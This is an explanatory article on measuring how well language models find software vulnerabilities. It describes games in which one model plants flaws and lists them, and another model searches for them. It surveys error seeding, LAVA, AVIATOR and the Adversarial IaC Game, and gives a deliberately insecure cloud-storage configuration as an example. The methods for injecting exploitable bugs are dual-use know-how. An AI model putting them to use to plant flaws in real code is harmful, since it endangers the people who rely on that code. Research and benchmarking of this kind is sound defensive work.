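# Evaluating how well language models find vulnerabilities with red-team and blue-team games that label themselves

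## How a red-team and blue-team game supplies its own labels

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its configuration that lets an attacker do something the owner never meant to allow, such as reading another customer's records. Large language models now search code for such flaws, and anyone who wants to rely on them needs to know how many they miss and how often they raise false alarms. One way to measure this is a game in which language models play both sides. The red-team model, or generator, plants vulnerabilities in code and lists them. The blue-team model, or detector, gets the code without the list and reports the vulnerabilities it finds. A scorer then compares the report with the list. Because the list supplies the labels, nobody has to label the test code by hand.

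### Why a detector needs known answers

A detector produces a list of suspected vulnerabilities, called findings. A reader cannot tell from the list alone which findings are correct or which vulnerabilities the detector missed. An evaluator needs ground truth, the correct answers, to score the findings. Without it, people compare tools by counting findings. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues complained in *LAVA* (2016) that researchers judged one bug-finding technique better than another if it simply found more bugs, and had no way to measure how many it missed.

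The same difficulty appears ten years later in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), where language models returned over 1,600 findings on web plugins, more than the researchers could check. They scored the models only on the publicly known vulnerabilities in four plugins and left every other finding, right or wrong, out of the result.

Security experts can label vulnerabilities by hand, but the work is slow. For *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025), two annotators, each with eight years' experience, traced which versions of a program a disclosed vulnerability affected. This took about half a person-hour per vulnerability, and they initially disagreed on 11.9 percent of the cases. Marking the vulnerable lines for *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) took two researchers about 80 person-hours. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues recount that an older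 set of just 14 buffer overflows (writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data), with inputs that trigger them, took about six months to build.

Manual labelling can produce good datasets. For *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous, in 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications. They published every label for others to audit, which was sensible because their company makes one of the 15 scanners they ranked. But the dataset grows only when somebody labels more code. Automatically labelled datasets grow faster but contain more mistakes. *VulValidate* (2026) re-examined 35,849 functions that existing datasets marked as vulnerable. It corrected 43 percent of the labels from BigVul, but confirmed 92 percent of those from PrimeVul, which had been cleaned more carefully.

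The other source of answers is the public record, chiefly the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each disclosed vulnerability a number. A review, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), found that this record is the dominant ground truth in its field. The supply shrinks quickly when an evaluator needs particular kinds of cases. For *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), researchers searched fourteen months of public advisories for business-logic vulnerabilities, which are flaws in what an application permits, such as a refund that a customer can claim twice. They found 154 and could turn 132 of them into test cases. *VULPO* (2025) ended up with 31 pairs of vulnerable and patched code for its final test on material unlike the training data.

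A model may also have read the public record of a vulnerability during training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this problem endemic to expert fields such as cybersecurity, where somebody must document the ground truth publicly before an evaluator can use it. Even a secret test can rest on source material that every model has seen. It is unclear how much this inflates scores. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents reproduced 48.3 percent of the Linux kernel vulnerabilities from before the model's training cutoff and 45.2 percent of the later ones (58.6 and 52.4 percent at a higher setting). With 58 and 42 cases in the two groups, these gaps could easily be chance. Freshly planted vulnerabilities avoid the simplest form of the problem because no advisory about them exists, though the model may still know the original program.

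### One game in five steps

*How It Works*, the guide to the open-source Adversarial IaC Game, describes a complete game. IaC stands for infrastructure as code, which means text files that a cloud provider's tools use to set up storage, networks and access rules.

The game starts with a task from one of its 114 scenarios, such as setting up a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud for encrypted patient health records.

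In the next step, planting, the generator writes a configuration that looks like an honest answer to the request but contains a few deliberate vulnerabilities. At the easy level, these are plain mistakes, such as missing encryption or public access to the bucket. The generator writes the host code (the program or configuration that holds the vulnerability) itself, whereas other games start from an existing program.

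In the third step, the generator writes a manifest that lists the type, location and evidence of each vulnerability it planted. Evaluators often take the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. The manifest can serve as the ground truth only if its entries are correct. This game therefore runs two static analysers, which check code against rules without running it, and scores only the entries they confirm. Without this kind of check, a phantom entry, which lists a vulnerability that is not in the code, would count as a vulnerability the detector should have found.

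The detector then receives only the code and reports its findings, each with a severity, a location and a quotation of the faulty code. The manifest stays hidden from the detector because the score is meaningless if the detector can get the answer without analysing the code's security. Any way of getting the answer without that analysis is called label leakage.

Last, a judge matches findings to manifest entries. Each finding or entry falls into one of the cells of this table.

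| | In the manifest | Not in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Detector does not report it | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

*Key Concepts*, the project's glossary, defines four scores from these counts. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the detector's findings that are correct. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of the planted vulnerabilities that the detector found. The evasion rate is the share it missed, or one minus recall. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high. Suppose the manifest lists three vulnerabilities and the detector reports four, two of which match. Precision is then 2/4, or 50 percent, recall is 2/3, or 67 percent, the evasion rate is 33 percent, and F1 is 0.57.

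Two of the table's cells, false positives and true negatives, are less reliable than they look. The glossary defines a false positive as anything the detector reports that is not in the manifest. But the generator may have introduced a real vulnerability by accident, or the host code may already have contained one. A detector that correctly reports such an unlisted vulnerability has its precision score lowered. True negatives are hard to count because a file has no definite number of places where nothing is wrong. To count them, an evaluator adds clean samples, which are prepared in the same way as the vulnerable samples but with nothing planted, and checks whether the detector reports anything in them.

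### Error seeding

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting faults in a program on purpose to estimate how many faults it still contained, a method called error seeding. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits Mills's internal memoranda and compares the method to a wildlife census. A biologist releases marked fish into a lake, makes a catch, and estimates the size of the population from the share of marked fish in the net.

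Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the software version. One member of a test team plants S faults in a program. The others test it without knowing where these are, and find s of the planted faults along with n native ones, which were there already. If testers find the same share of both kinds, then s/S = n/N, where N is the total number of native faults, and so

N = S × n / s.

Suppose the team plants 20 faults and the testers find 15 of them, along with 6 native faults. The testers found three quarters of the planted faults, so they should have found about three quarters of the native ones too. That gives an estimate of N = 20 × 6 / 15 = 8 native faults, of which two probably remain undiscovered. The share of planted faults found, s/S, is called recall in the modern game. Mills used it to estimate the number of native faults in the program, while a red-team and blue-team game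 uses it to measure how well the searcher finds faults.

The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as native ones. If the testers in the example catch 75 percent of the planted faults but only 30 percent of the native ones, the 6 native faults they found imply a total of 20, not 8. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* raises the possibility that some errors may be found right away while others are hard for anyone to find, in which case testers effectively sample only the easier errors and the estimate covers only those. Pfleeger adds that a team cannot imitate a program's typical faults before it has found them. Games between language models depend on the same assumption, since recall on planted vulnerabilities predicts recall on real ones only to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

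Small counts also make the estimate less accurate. In one example from the 1977 report, a program contains 20 marked errors and a tester finds 25 errors in all. If 5 of the 25 are marked, the estimated total is 100. If 4 are marked, it is 125, and if 6 are marked, it is 83.

### LAVA

In Mills's method, a person had to invent each fault. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues automated this step for C programs with LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition).

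To choose where to insert a bug, the system runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file ends up, a technique called dynamic taint analysis. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, meaning they have decided few branches and gone through little computation. It then looks for an attack point, a later point in the same run where a function receives a value that would cause a memory error if it were wrong. Finally, it makes a small edit to the source code so that when the chosen bytes hold one particular value, the program corrupts the function's argument and reads or writes outside its proper memory. On any other input, the program behaves as before.

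Each bug comes with an input that triggers it, because the edit that adds the bug also determines what the trigger must be. The system writes the required value into the right bytes of the original file, compiles the altered program, runs it on the altered file, and keeps the bug only if the program crashes as intended. An input or script that triggers a bug this way is called a proof of vulnerability. The system tried 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs. The share that caused the intended crash ranged from 9.6 percent in the command shell bash to 53.2 percent in readelf, which displays the structure of program files.

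The team then tried two tools, whose names it withheld. One was a fuzzer, which feeds a program many altered inputs. The other was a symbolic executor, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a crash. Given five hours per program on a set of 2,265 bugs in four small Unix utilities, the two together found 41, or 1.8 percent. Detection rates like this depend heavily on how the bugs were built. One utility, `who`, held 2,136 of the bugs, many of them sharing an attack point, and the symbolic executor could find only one bug per attack point. In the other three utilities, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, about 18 percent. On a second set of 69 bugs, each in its own copy of a program, the fuzzer's success ranged from zero, where only one exact four-byte value would trigger the bug, to 79 percent for one group of bugs with a wide range of triggering values.

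LAVA also had limits that matter for its successors. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues measured only misses, and they saw no way to measure false alarms without extensive manual work for tools that only point at a suspicious line. The injection sometimes created unintended bugs. The tools found some of these, and the team had to remove them and rerun the test. The method also could not plant logic errors or cryptographic flaws, which are not caused by a stray byte reaching the wrong place.

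### What language models changed

A language model can make edits that no fixed pattern describes, so it can plant a considerably wider range of flaws than pattern-based tools can. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) presents a model-based method that targeted 49 types of vulnerability in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and could inject 25. The two pattern-based tools used for comparison plant six and seven types. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, used models to plant 1,034 vulnerabilities from 63 weakness categories in 80 C and C++ projects. Each has a proof of vulnerability that works on the altered program and fails on the original. Models can also plant logic flaws. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, built one training set with 186 vulnerable sites, 78 of them in business logic.

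The other change is that a model can describe its work in words. *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes to store a manifest with every planted flaw, giving its CWE type, the components it affects and the path that triggers it. Logic flaws need a description like this because they may never crash the program. But the manifest may be false because a model generates it, whereas LAVA's records followed mechanically from its edits and a crash confirmed each one.

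### Three uses of a game

The game can rank detectors by giving them the same samples and comparing their recall and precision. It can also rank generators by evasion rate if the detector is held fixed. Terry, who wrote the Adversarial IaC Game, lists both rankings in *Citation & Research* (2026) among the questions the game is meant to answer. The generator ranking is more fragile because a generator can raise its own evasion rate, without penalty, by listing vulnerabilities it never planted. In a comparison of detectors, these phantom entries hurt every detector about equally, unless one happens to report the same vulnerability.

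The third use is to produce training data. *BlueCodeAgent* (2025) uses part of its red-team output to improve the blue team and the rest to test it. Lbath and colleagues trained models on records of successful work with their planted vulnerabilities, and their largest model went from patching 58.0 percent of real vulnerabilities to patching 72.7 percent. The evidence on detection is more modest. Pahwa and colleagues trained attackers and defenders against each other, with labels that came from running the code rather than from a manifest. On four applications not used in its training, their detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on vulnerable and on clean code) of 64.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model without this training, scored 4.4 points lower than the detector.

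## Having a model plant vulnerabilities and list them

Before the generator can start, the organiser, the person who runs the evaluation, has to choose what code it will work on, how many vulnerabilities to plant, which types to use and how subtle to make them. The organiser also has to set a fixed format for the manifest.

### New code or existing code

A generator can write the host code from a task description, as it does in the Adversarial IaC Game. This makes samples easy to produce, and no model can have seen the code before. Having the whole file in context also helps the generator record where each vulnerability is. *ChainVul* (2026) notes that artificial vulnerabilities in benchmarks are fairly easy to build and have clear boundaries, while those from real software are more realistic and varied. The main drawback of newly generated code is that it is usually small and tidy. Giving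 a detector one short configuration file doesn't test whether it can find the relevant file in a large codebase.

The alternative is to edit a real project. In *SWE-Duel*, an open-source contest for coding models, the generator adds a feature to one of 15 existing projects and hides a bug in the same change. The detector reviews the change and has to fix the bug without breaking the feature. The bugs can be of any kind, but the same set-up would work for vulnerabilities alone. Before accepting a change, the program checks its form, runs tests for both the feature and the bug, and has a model review it as the detector would.

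Using real projects takes more work. *SWE-Duel* needs a separate software environment for each project and has to skip tests that failed before anyone planted a bug. A real project may also contain vulnerabilities that nobody listed, and a model may remember the original version.

*Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection*, a research plan without results, proposes dividing the work of planting a vulnerability among four agents. A planner chooses the type of vulnerability and where to put it, using CodeQL, a tool that traces how data moves through a program. An implementer makes a small change that may span several files, a reviewer rejects changes that look artificial, and a verifier rebuilds the project and runs its tests.

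New code is good enough for comparing detectors on a narrow skill, such as reading cloud configurations. An organiser who wants to predict performance on large programs needs to plant vulnerabilities in large programs.

### One vulnerability or several

A sample with one vulnerability is the easiest to score, because a correct finding can only refer to that one. *AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) recommends a single type of weakness per sample for this reason. Real files often contain more than one vulnerability, though, and detectors can do much worse on those files.

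In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar (2025) planted one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in each of 40,000 files written in C, C++, Python or JavaScript. Llama-3.3-70B reached an F1 of 0.97 on C files with one vulnerability, but performance fell by up to 40 percent in the files with the most vulnerabilities. In complex Python files, recall dropped below 0.30 because models reported too few vulnerabilities. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Even so, a recall figure means little unless the evaluator also gives the number of vulnerabilities per file.

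If a file has two planted vulnerabilities, recall for that file can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so the organiser needs many files for a stable average. Planting more vulnerabilities in each file is a poor substitute, because a detector that misinterprets a file may miss all of them. The organiser therefore learns less from ten vulnerabilities in one file than from ten in separate files.

### Who chooses the types

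The organiser can name the type of each vulnerability or leave the choice to the model. *Strategies*, part of the Adversarial IaC Game's manual, describes settings for both. With `database`, the types come from the rules of Trivy, one of the game's two static analysers. With `novel`, the model invents vulnerabilities from general security principles, and `mixed` takes half from each source. The organiser can also restrict the model to one area, such as encryption or logging.

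Types from a rule database are easy to check because each already has a rule. They also limit the test to vulnerabilities that a free program can find without a language model. Novel types remove that limit, but *Strategies* tells users not to expect Trivy or Checkov, the other analyser, to confirm them. Two people who leave this setting at its default can run different tests without noticing, because the default varies. A single game uses `database` by default, according to *adversarial-iac game*, while *Batch Experiments* gives `mixed` as the default for a series of games.

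When the organiser names the vulnerability types, the request has to be specific. AVIATOR receives a CWE type with every function. On four samples whose types were broad categories about confidentiality, it succeeded once. When Lbath and colleagues asked for a specific weakness instead, it succeeded on three of the four. The sample is small, but the improvement is plausible because a model can hardly plant "exposure of information" without knowing what information to expose, or to whom.

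If the model chooses which types of vulnerability to plant, it will probably favour those it handles best. A detector that is a similar model may also handle those types well, which would make the test easier than the organiser intended. Fixing the mix of types in advance is safer when comparing detectors.

### Setting the difficulty

The Adversarial IaC Game has three levels of difficulty, which *Difficulties* describes as follows.

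| Level | Vulnerabilities | What the detector has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–2 | Notice an obvious error, such as missing encryption |
| Medium | 2–3 | Compare different resources in the configuration |
| Hard | 1–2 | Follow conditions and references across resources and files |

The levels change how subtle the vulnerabilities are, but none includes an instruction to make more mistakes, and the manifest must be accurate at every level. A generator told to be careless would introduce errors that it did not list, and the manifest would no longer be a usable answer key.

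The number of vulnerabilities still differs between levels, and this alone can change precision. A detector that finds every vulnerability and raises one false alarm per file has 75 percent precision on a file with three planted vulnerabilities and 50 percent on a file with one. The medium level can therefore show higher precision than the other two even if the detector works equally well on all three. An organiser who wants to compare levels should plant the same number in each.

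A generator asked for a vulnerability of a given difficulty may fail to produce one. Features of the code itself, such as the number of function calls leading to the vulnerability, are easier to verify. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which presents a system that finds and patches bugs automatically, describes test programs built with varied call depths and control flow, with some vulnerabilities placed deep in chains of function calls. Depth is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. A vulnerability that is hard to find may also be easy to fix, so *ATLANTIS* treats finding and patching as separate problems.

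### What a manifest entry should contain

According to *Key Concepts*, manifest entries in the Adversarial IaC Game have a type, while findings instead have a severity and a suggested fix. Both contain a location and evidence, which a judge can compare, but the judge may have to infer a finding's type from its text.

The type field lets the evaluator calculate recall separately for, say, encryption and access control. The location distinguishes vulnerabilities of the same type, but it is not enough to judge a detection, because a detector can point at the right line and give the wrong reason. *ChainVul* describes benchmarks that count a detection as successful just for being near the labelled location. The evidence, usually a quotation of the faulty code, lets a person or program check the entry without reading the whole file.

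A trigger and a severity rating are also worth adding to each entry. The trigger describes what an attacker would do and what would happen. Writing it forces the generator to explain why the code is vulnerable, and it often gives a checker something to test. *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* proposes also including a working proof of vulnerability where an agent can produce one. The severity rating lets the evaluator see whether the detector missed anything serious. It is the least reliable field because it depends on judgement, so the organiser should give the generator a written scale.

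The following example shows a complete manifest. A hospital asks for cloud storage for patient records. It wants encryption, access for its own staff only, and a private log of who opened each file. The generator writes this configuration, `storage.conf`, shown here in a simplified notation:

```
 1  bucket patient_records
 2    versioning  = on
 3    log_to      = access_logs
 4
 5  policy records_access
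 6    bucket      = patient_records
 7    allow       = read
 8    accounts    = any
 9
10  bucket access_logs
11    encryption  = on
12    public_read = on
```

A bucket is a container for files. Assume that this storage service encrypts files only when the configuration tells it to. (Amazon's service has encrypted new files by default since 2023, so there the first entry below would concern who controls the key.) The manifest has three entries:

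| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Missing encryption of sensitive data (CWE-311) | Incorrect permissions on a critical resource (CWE-732) | Files accessible to outside parties (CWE-552) |
| File and line | `storage.conf`, lines 1–3 | `storage.conf`, line 8 | `storage.conf`, line 12 |
| Evidence | `patient_records` has no `encryption` setting | `accounts = any` in the policy for `patient_records` | `public_read = on` for `access_logs` |
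| Trigger | Someone obtains a copy of the stored files and reads them without a key | Someone with an account outside the hospital requests a patient's file and receives it | Someone opens the log without signing in and sees who read which file |
| Severity | High | Critical | Medium |

Even for these plain mistakes, it can be unclear how to fill in the fields. Entry 1 has no faulty line because the problem is a missing setting, so the manifest gives the whole block as the location. In the Adversarial IaC Game, a default filter removes any finding that does not cite the exact line causing the vulnerability, so an organiser should tell both models how to cite something that is missing.

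Entries 2 and 3 have overlapping types, since both let outsiders read files and a competent detector might label either one CWE-732. Their line numbers distinguish them. Entry 3 also shows why the trigger is useful. A public bucket is normal for a website's images, but here it is a vulnerability because of the information in the log.

### The Adversarial IaC Game in full

Terry divides the game's 114 scenarios into 18 domains, including healthcare, finance and government. In one scenario, the generator must write the configuration for a private network with public and private sections. In another, it must write the access roles for an automated software pipeline, with only the permissions the pipeline needs. Some scenarios name a legal or industry standard, such as the American health privacy law HIPAA. The generator can write for Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, in the configuration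 languages Terraform or CloudFormation.

A single model can do the generator's whole job, or four agents can share it in a chain. *Game Modes* calls these agents the Architect, Selector, Generator and Reviewer, and presents the chain as a way to produce stealthier vulnerabilities. The detector can also be a group of specialists. Reporting everything that any member found tends to raise recall and lower precision, while reporting only what all members found tends to do the opposite. An evaluator who wants to measure one model should use a single agent on each side, because otherwise the score also reflects how well the group is organised.

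The default model for both sides is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. An organiser should replace it with current models, preferably from different developers. Models with similar training are more prone to phantom concordance, in which both sides agree on a vulnerability that does not exist.

The validator runs Trivy and Checkov, then saves the manifest entries they confirm to one file and the rest to another. Manifest accuracy, defined in *Key Concepts*, is the share of entries that the tools confirm. If the patient-records manifest had a fourth entry that neither tool confirmed, manifest accuracy would be 75 percent, and the game would score the detector on the other three.

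This check biases the game in favour of Trivy and Checkov, because the scored manifest contains only vulnerabilities that those tools have already confirmed. *adversarial-iac blue-team* lets the detector use them too, with or without a language model. A detector that repeated their output would find nearly all the listed vulnerabilities, even if it missed others in the code. The game can therefore compare language models with one another, but it cannot fairly compare them with these two analysers, although Terry lists that comparison among the game's uses.

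It is also unclear how the validator should treat novel vulnerabilities. The general rule excludes every entry that the tools do not confirm, but the tools may have no rule for a novel vulnerability. The guide describes a separate check in which models from OpenAI and Google must agree on matches for novel vulnerabilities. Anyone publishing results with the `novel` or `mixed` setting should report how many novel entries counted towards the score.

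An organiser can also run each step of the game by hand. The detector's command then takes a directory that contains both the code and the manifest, so the manifest stays hidden from the model only if the program passes it just the code. The organiser should verify that it does.

The judge pairs findings with entries by a matching algorithm, and the game then saves these files:

| File | Contents |
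|---|---|
| `code/main.tf` | The configuration with the planted vulnerabilities |
| `red_team_manifest.json` | Every entry the generator wrote |
| `scored_manifest.json` | Entries that the static analysers confirmed |
| `phantom_manifest.json` | Entries that they did not confirm |
| `blue_team_findings.json` | The detector's findings |
| `game_result.json` | Scores, matches, timing and settings |
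| `game.log` | A record of the whole run |

Keeping both the original and the filtered manifest is one of the best features of the design, because readers can check whether the validator threw out real vulnerabilities and recalculate the score if it did. Despite its name, `phantom_manifest.json` may contain some real vulnerabilities. Terry also asks researchers to report the version, models, scenarios, difficulty and strategies they used, which another team would need to repeat the test.

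The game's manual contains no measured results. *Difficulties* mentions a paper with results from the hard level but gives no figures from it. *Key Concepts* states that models without a reasoning mode reach only 60 to 77 percent precision, but it doesn't name the models or give the number of games. For now, the game is useful as a design to copy and improve, but it provides no good evidence about how well any model finds vulnerabilities.

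### AVIATOR

AVIATOR has measured results, both for planting vulnerabilities and for detectors trained with its output. It edits single functions, mostly in C and C++, and has no detector playing against it. Lbath and colleagues interviewed three security researchers (two of them co-authors) about how they would plant a vulnerability by hand, then divided the work among 13 agents, of which nine are language models and four are conventional tools.

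The system starts with a clean function and a type of weakness from the CWE list. One model describes what the function does, where outside data enters and where sensitive operations happen. A tool looks up the weakness in a catalogue of 133 types. A second model lists the safeguards that prevent this weakness, such as a check on the length of an input. A third edits the function to introduce it, using four similar pairs of clean and vulnerable functions as examples. A fourth repairs formatting and cut-off code.

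A tool then compares the new function with the original, and if only spaces or comments have changed, a model tries again. Two more models review whether the edit introduces the requested weakness and leaves the rest of the function working. Next, the static analyser Cppcheck examines the code, and another model uses its output to decide whether the vulnerability is present. If it isn't, the system tries to repair the code and, if that fails, returns to the editing step. It stops after ten attempts.

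Most of these checks rely on a model's opinion, so Lbath and colleagues measured success separately. For two sets of small functions, they used ESBMC, a program that searches systematically for executions that cause an error. Averaged over five runs, it confirmed 95 percent of the vulnerabilities planted in 34 functions from SARD100 and 91 percent of those planted in 38 functions from FormAI, a more complex set. For PrimeVul, which contains functions from real projects, three authors inspected 100 results by hand. They could judge 97 and found the weakness in 90 of those, or 93 percent.

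The comparison with earlier methods looks like this:

| Method | How it plants vulnerabilities | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VulGen | Edit patterns from past security fixes | 69% |
| VinJ | Edit patterns from past security fixes | 69% |
| VGX | Edit patterns, mostly changing one statement | 90% |
| VulScribeR | A language model with retrieved examples | 82% |
| AVIATOR | A chain of models and tools | 93% |

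AVIATOR's figure is the average over its three test sets, while the others come from earlier publications that used different but overlapping data. Its lead over VulGen and VinJ is large enough to take seriously. Its lead over VGX could be due to chance, because a result of 93 percent on 97 functions has a margin of error of about five points in either direction. AVIATOR's clearer advantage over VGX is that it covers 133 types of weakness, compared with 23.

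The chain of agents matters more than the choice of model. When a single model did everything in one step, it succeeded on 31 percent of the FormAI functions. The full chain raised this to 85 percent with the same model, and training the editing model on 3,789 pairs of real functions raised it to 91 percent. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger general-purpose model, reached only 77 percent with the full chain. On the simpler SARD100 functions, the single model working in one step succeeded on 84 percent. An organiser who asks one model to plant a vulnerability should therefore expect many failures on complicated code, at least with models of that generation. The full system produced 5,000 functions in under five hours on eight graphics processors.

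Success here means only that the function contains the weakness. Whether an attacker could exploit it often depends on code outside the function. Failed insertions also lower measured recall. If an organiser used AVIATOR's output without further checks and 7 percent of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would get a recall of 93 percent because it would report only the real vulnerabilities.

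Lbath and colleagues also tried using the planted vulnerabilities as training data. They added 5,000 of them to each of two training sets, trained four detection models on each set, and tested the models on functions from real projects. F1 was on average 21.8 percent higher than without the added samples, and 2.9 percent higher than with VulScribeR's samples. These are relative gains from a low base, and no model reached an F1 of 0.24.

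### Clean samples from the same generator

Every difficulty level in the Adversarial IaC Game plants at least one vulnerability, so an organiser who wants to measure false alarms has to add clean samples separately. If those samples are good code written by people, they differ from the model-written vulnerable samples in more than security. Model-written code may have more comments, different names or a more regular layout, and a detector could use these signs to guess which files contain vulnerabilities.

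Edited code has the same problem. AVIATOR's early versions produced cut-off functions and too many comments, and the final version still passes every vulnerable function through an agent that tidies the formatting. The original function, used as the clean sample, never goes through these steps. A fairer clean sample would go through the same steps, but with a request for a harmless edit.

For the hospital, the organiser would give the same model the same task and settings but tell it to plant nothing. The resulting configuration should encrypt the records, limit access to staff and keep the log private, and its manifest should be empty. Suppose the organiser makes ten such pairs, and a detector reports missing encryption in eight of the vulnerable files and seven of the clean ones. Its eight correct findings are then mostly guesswork, which recall alone would not show.

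The clean samples measure false alarms only on code that this generator writes. An organiser who wants to know the false-alarm rate on human-written code should add a set of such code and report its results separately. Clean samples need the same checks as vulnerable ones, because a model told to plant nothing can still write insecure code by accident.

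## Checking that the manifest is true

A manifest can list vulnerabilities that are not in the code or omit ones that are. Either mistake changes the detector's score, even though its findings are the same.

### How a wrong manifest changes the score

Suppose a manifest has 100 entries, of which 80 are real and 20 are phantom. The detector finds 60 of the 80 real vulnerabilities, so its true recall is 75 percent. An evaluator who trusts the manifest divides by 100 instead of 80. If the detector reports none of the phantoms, its measured recall is 60 percent. If it also reports 18 of the phantoms, the evaluator counts 78 matches and measures recall as 78 percent.

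In general,

measured recall = (1 − q) × r + q × a,

where q is the share of entries that are phantom, r is the true recall, and a is the share of phantoms that the detector also reports. The measured figure is correct only when a equals r, which here means reporting 15 of the 20 phantoms. A believable score is therefore no evidence that the manifest is accurate.

Phantoms can also reverse a ranking. A second detector that finds 50 of the real vulnerabilities but reports 18 phantoms scores 68 percent, eight points ahead of a detector that finds 60 and reports no phantoms. If the second detector reports nothing else, its precision also looks perfect, although 18 of its 68 findings are false.

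Unlisted vulnerabilities distort recall because they are missing from the total. Suppose the generator accidentally introduced another 20 real vulnerabilities into the same code, and the detector finds 5 of them. The detector has then found 65 of 100 real vulnerabilities, so its recall is 65 percent. An evaluator who removes the phantoms and scores only the 80 listed vulnerabilities still calculates recall as 75 percent (60 of 80), and counts the five extra findings as false positives.

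Accidental weaknesses like these are common enough to matter. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) cites a study of real GitHub projects in which 29.5 percent of the Python snippets from Copilot and similar tools contained security weaknesses. Current models may write safer code, but any accidental weakness in newly generated host code still ends up in the sample.

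Existing projects have the same problem. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems searched open-source software for planted vulnerabilities. Galea Curmi and Wilde report in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) that the systems also found 18 real ones that nobody had planted.

When the generator edits an existing program, the organiser can look for older vulnerabilities by running detectors on the original version first. A finding that appears in both versions is either an older vulnerability or a false alarm, because the planted vulnerability exists only in the altered version. One detector is not enough. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software on one production codebase and confirmed 265 distinct security problems. The most productive combination found only 60.4 percent of them in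 two runs.

### Phantom concordance

In phantom concordance, the generator and the detector agree because they make the same mistake. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would rarely agree on 18 of 20 phantoms.

For example, the first manifest entry for the hospital's storage configuration in the previous section would be a phantom on Amazon's service, which now encrypts new files by default. A generator trained on older text could still list the missing encryption setting as a vulnerability. If a detector trained on the same text also reported it, the judge would record a match.

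The Adversarial IaC Game reports a phantom concordance rate, which is the share of matches with entries its static analysers did not confirm. In the example with 78 matches, this rate would be 18/78, or 23 percent, if the analysers confirmed every real entry and no phantoms. In practice, the rate also includes matches with real vulnerabilities that the analysers cannot detect.

Multiple-choice tests give an idea of how often models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. When both were wrong, models from the same company were more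 likely to agree, and so were models with high overall accuracy, even if they came from different companies.

There is direct evidence from security as well. For *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues asked six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge individual functions. All six flagged some of the same harmless C code as vulnerable. (The researchers were promoting a security model of their own, which they say got this code right.)

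Some of this overlap would occur even without shared training, because the models raise many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43.1 percent of the harmless functions and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 45.8 percent. Two detectors with these rates would both flag about 20 percent of harmless functions even if their errors were unrelated. False matches are less likely in a game, because the two models must also describe the same flaw in the same place.

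Models can overlap much less when they write their own answers. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched records of computer activity for traces of an attack. Of the distinct false positives, 350 came from only one or two models and 19 came from four or more.

How often models invent the same thing seems to depend on the kind of mistake. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines code in the programming language Rust in which models referred to things that do not exist. More than one model invented the same item in 55 percent of the cases involving modules (named units of code), but in only 25 percent of the others, which depended more on the surrounding code. If vulnerabilities follow this pattern, phantom concordance should be more common for stock complaints, such as a missing encryption setting, than for flaws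 in one program's logic. But none of these experiments measured it in a game.

### Confirmation by static analysers

The easiest check is to run static analysers on the code and keep only the manifest entries they confirm, as Terry's validator does. This removes entries for vulnerabilities that don't exist, but it also removes entries for real vulnerabilities that the analysers have no rule for.

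In the example with 100 entries, suppose the analysers drop all 20 phantoms along with 30 real entries, 12 of which the detector had found. The detector found 48 of the 50 remaining entries, so its measured recall is 96 percent, while its true recall is still 75 percent. Without any check, the evaluator would have measured 60 or 78 percent, both closer to the true figure.

Losing the 30 real entries inflates the detector's recall because vulnerabilities simple enough for a rule to catch are often easy for a detector too. In the example, the detector found 96 percent of the confirmed vulnerabilities but only 40 percent of the real ones that the analysers dropped. If the analysers had dropped entries at random, the detector would have found about three quarters of the dropped ones, and recall on the rest would have stayed near 75 percent.

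An organiser can correct for this by inspecting a random sample of the dropped entries. Suppose a person checks 20 of the 50 and finds that 12 are real, 5 of which the detector found. Scaling up to all 50 gives about 30 real vulnerabilities, of which the detector found about 12.5. The corrected recall is (48 + 12.5) / (50 + 30), or 76 percent.

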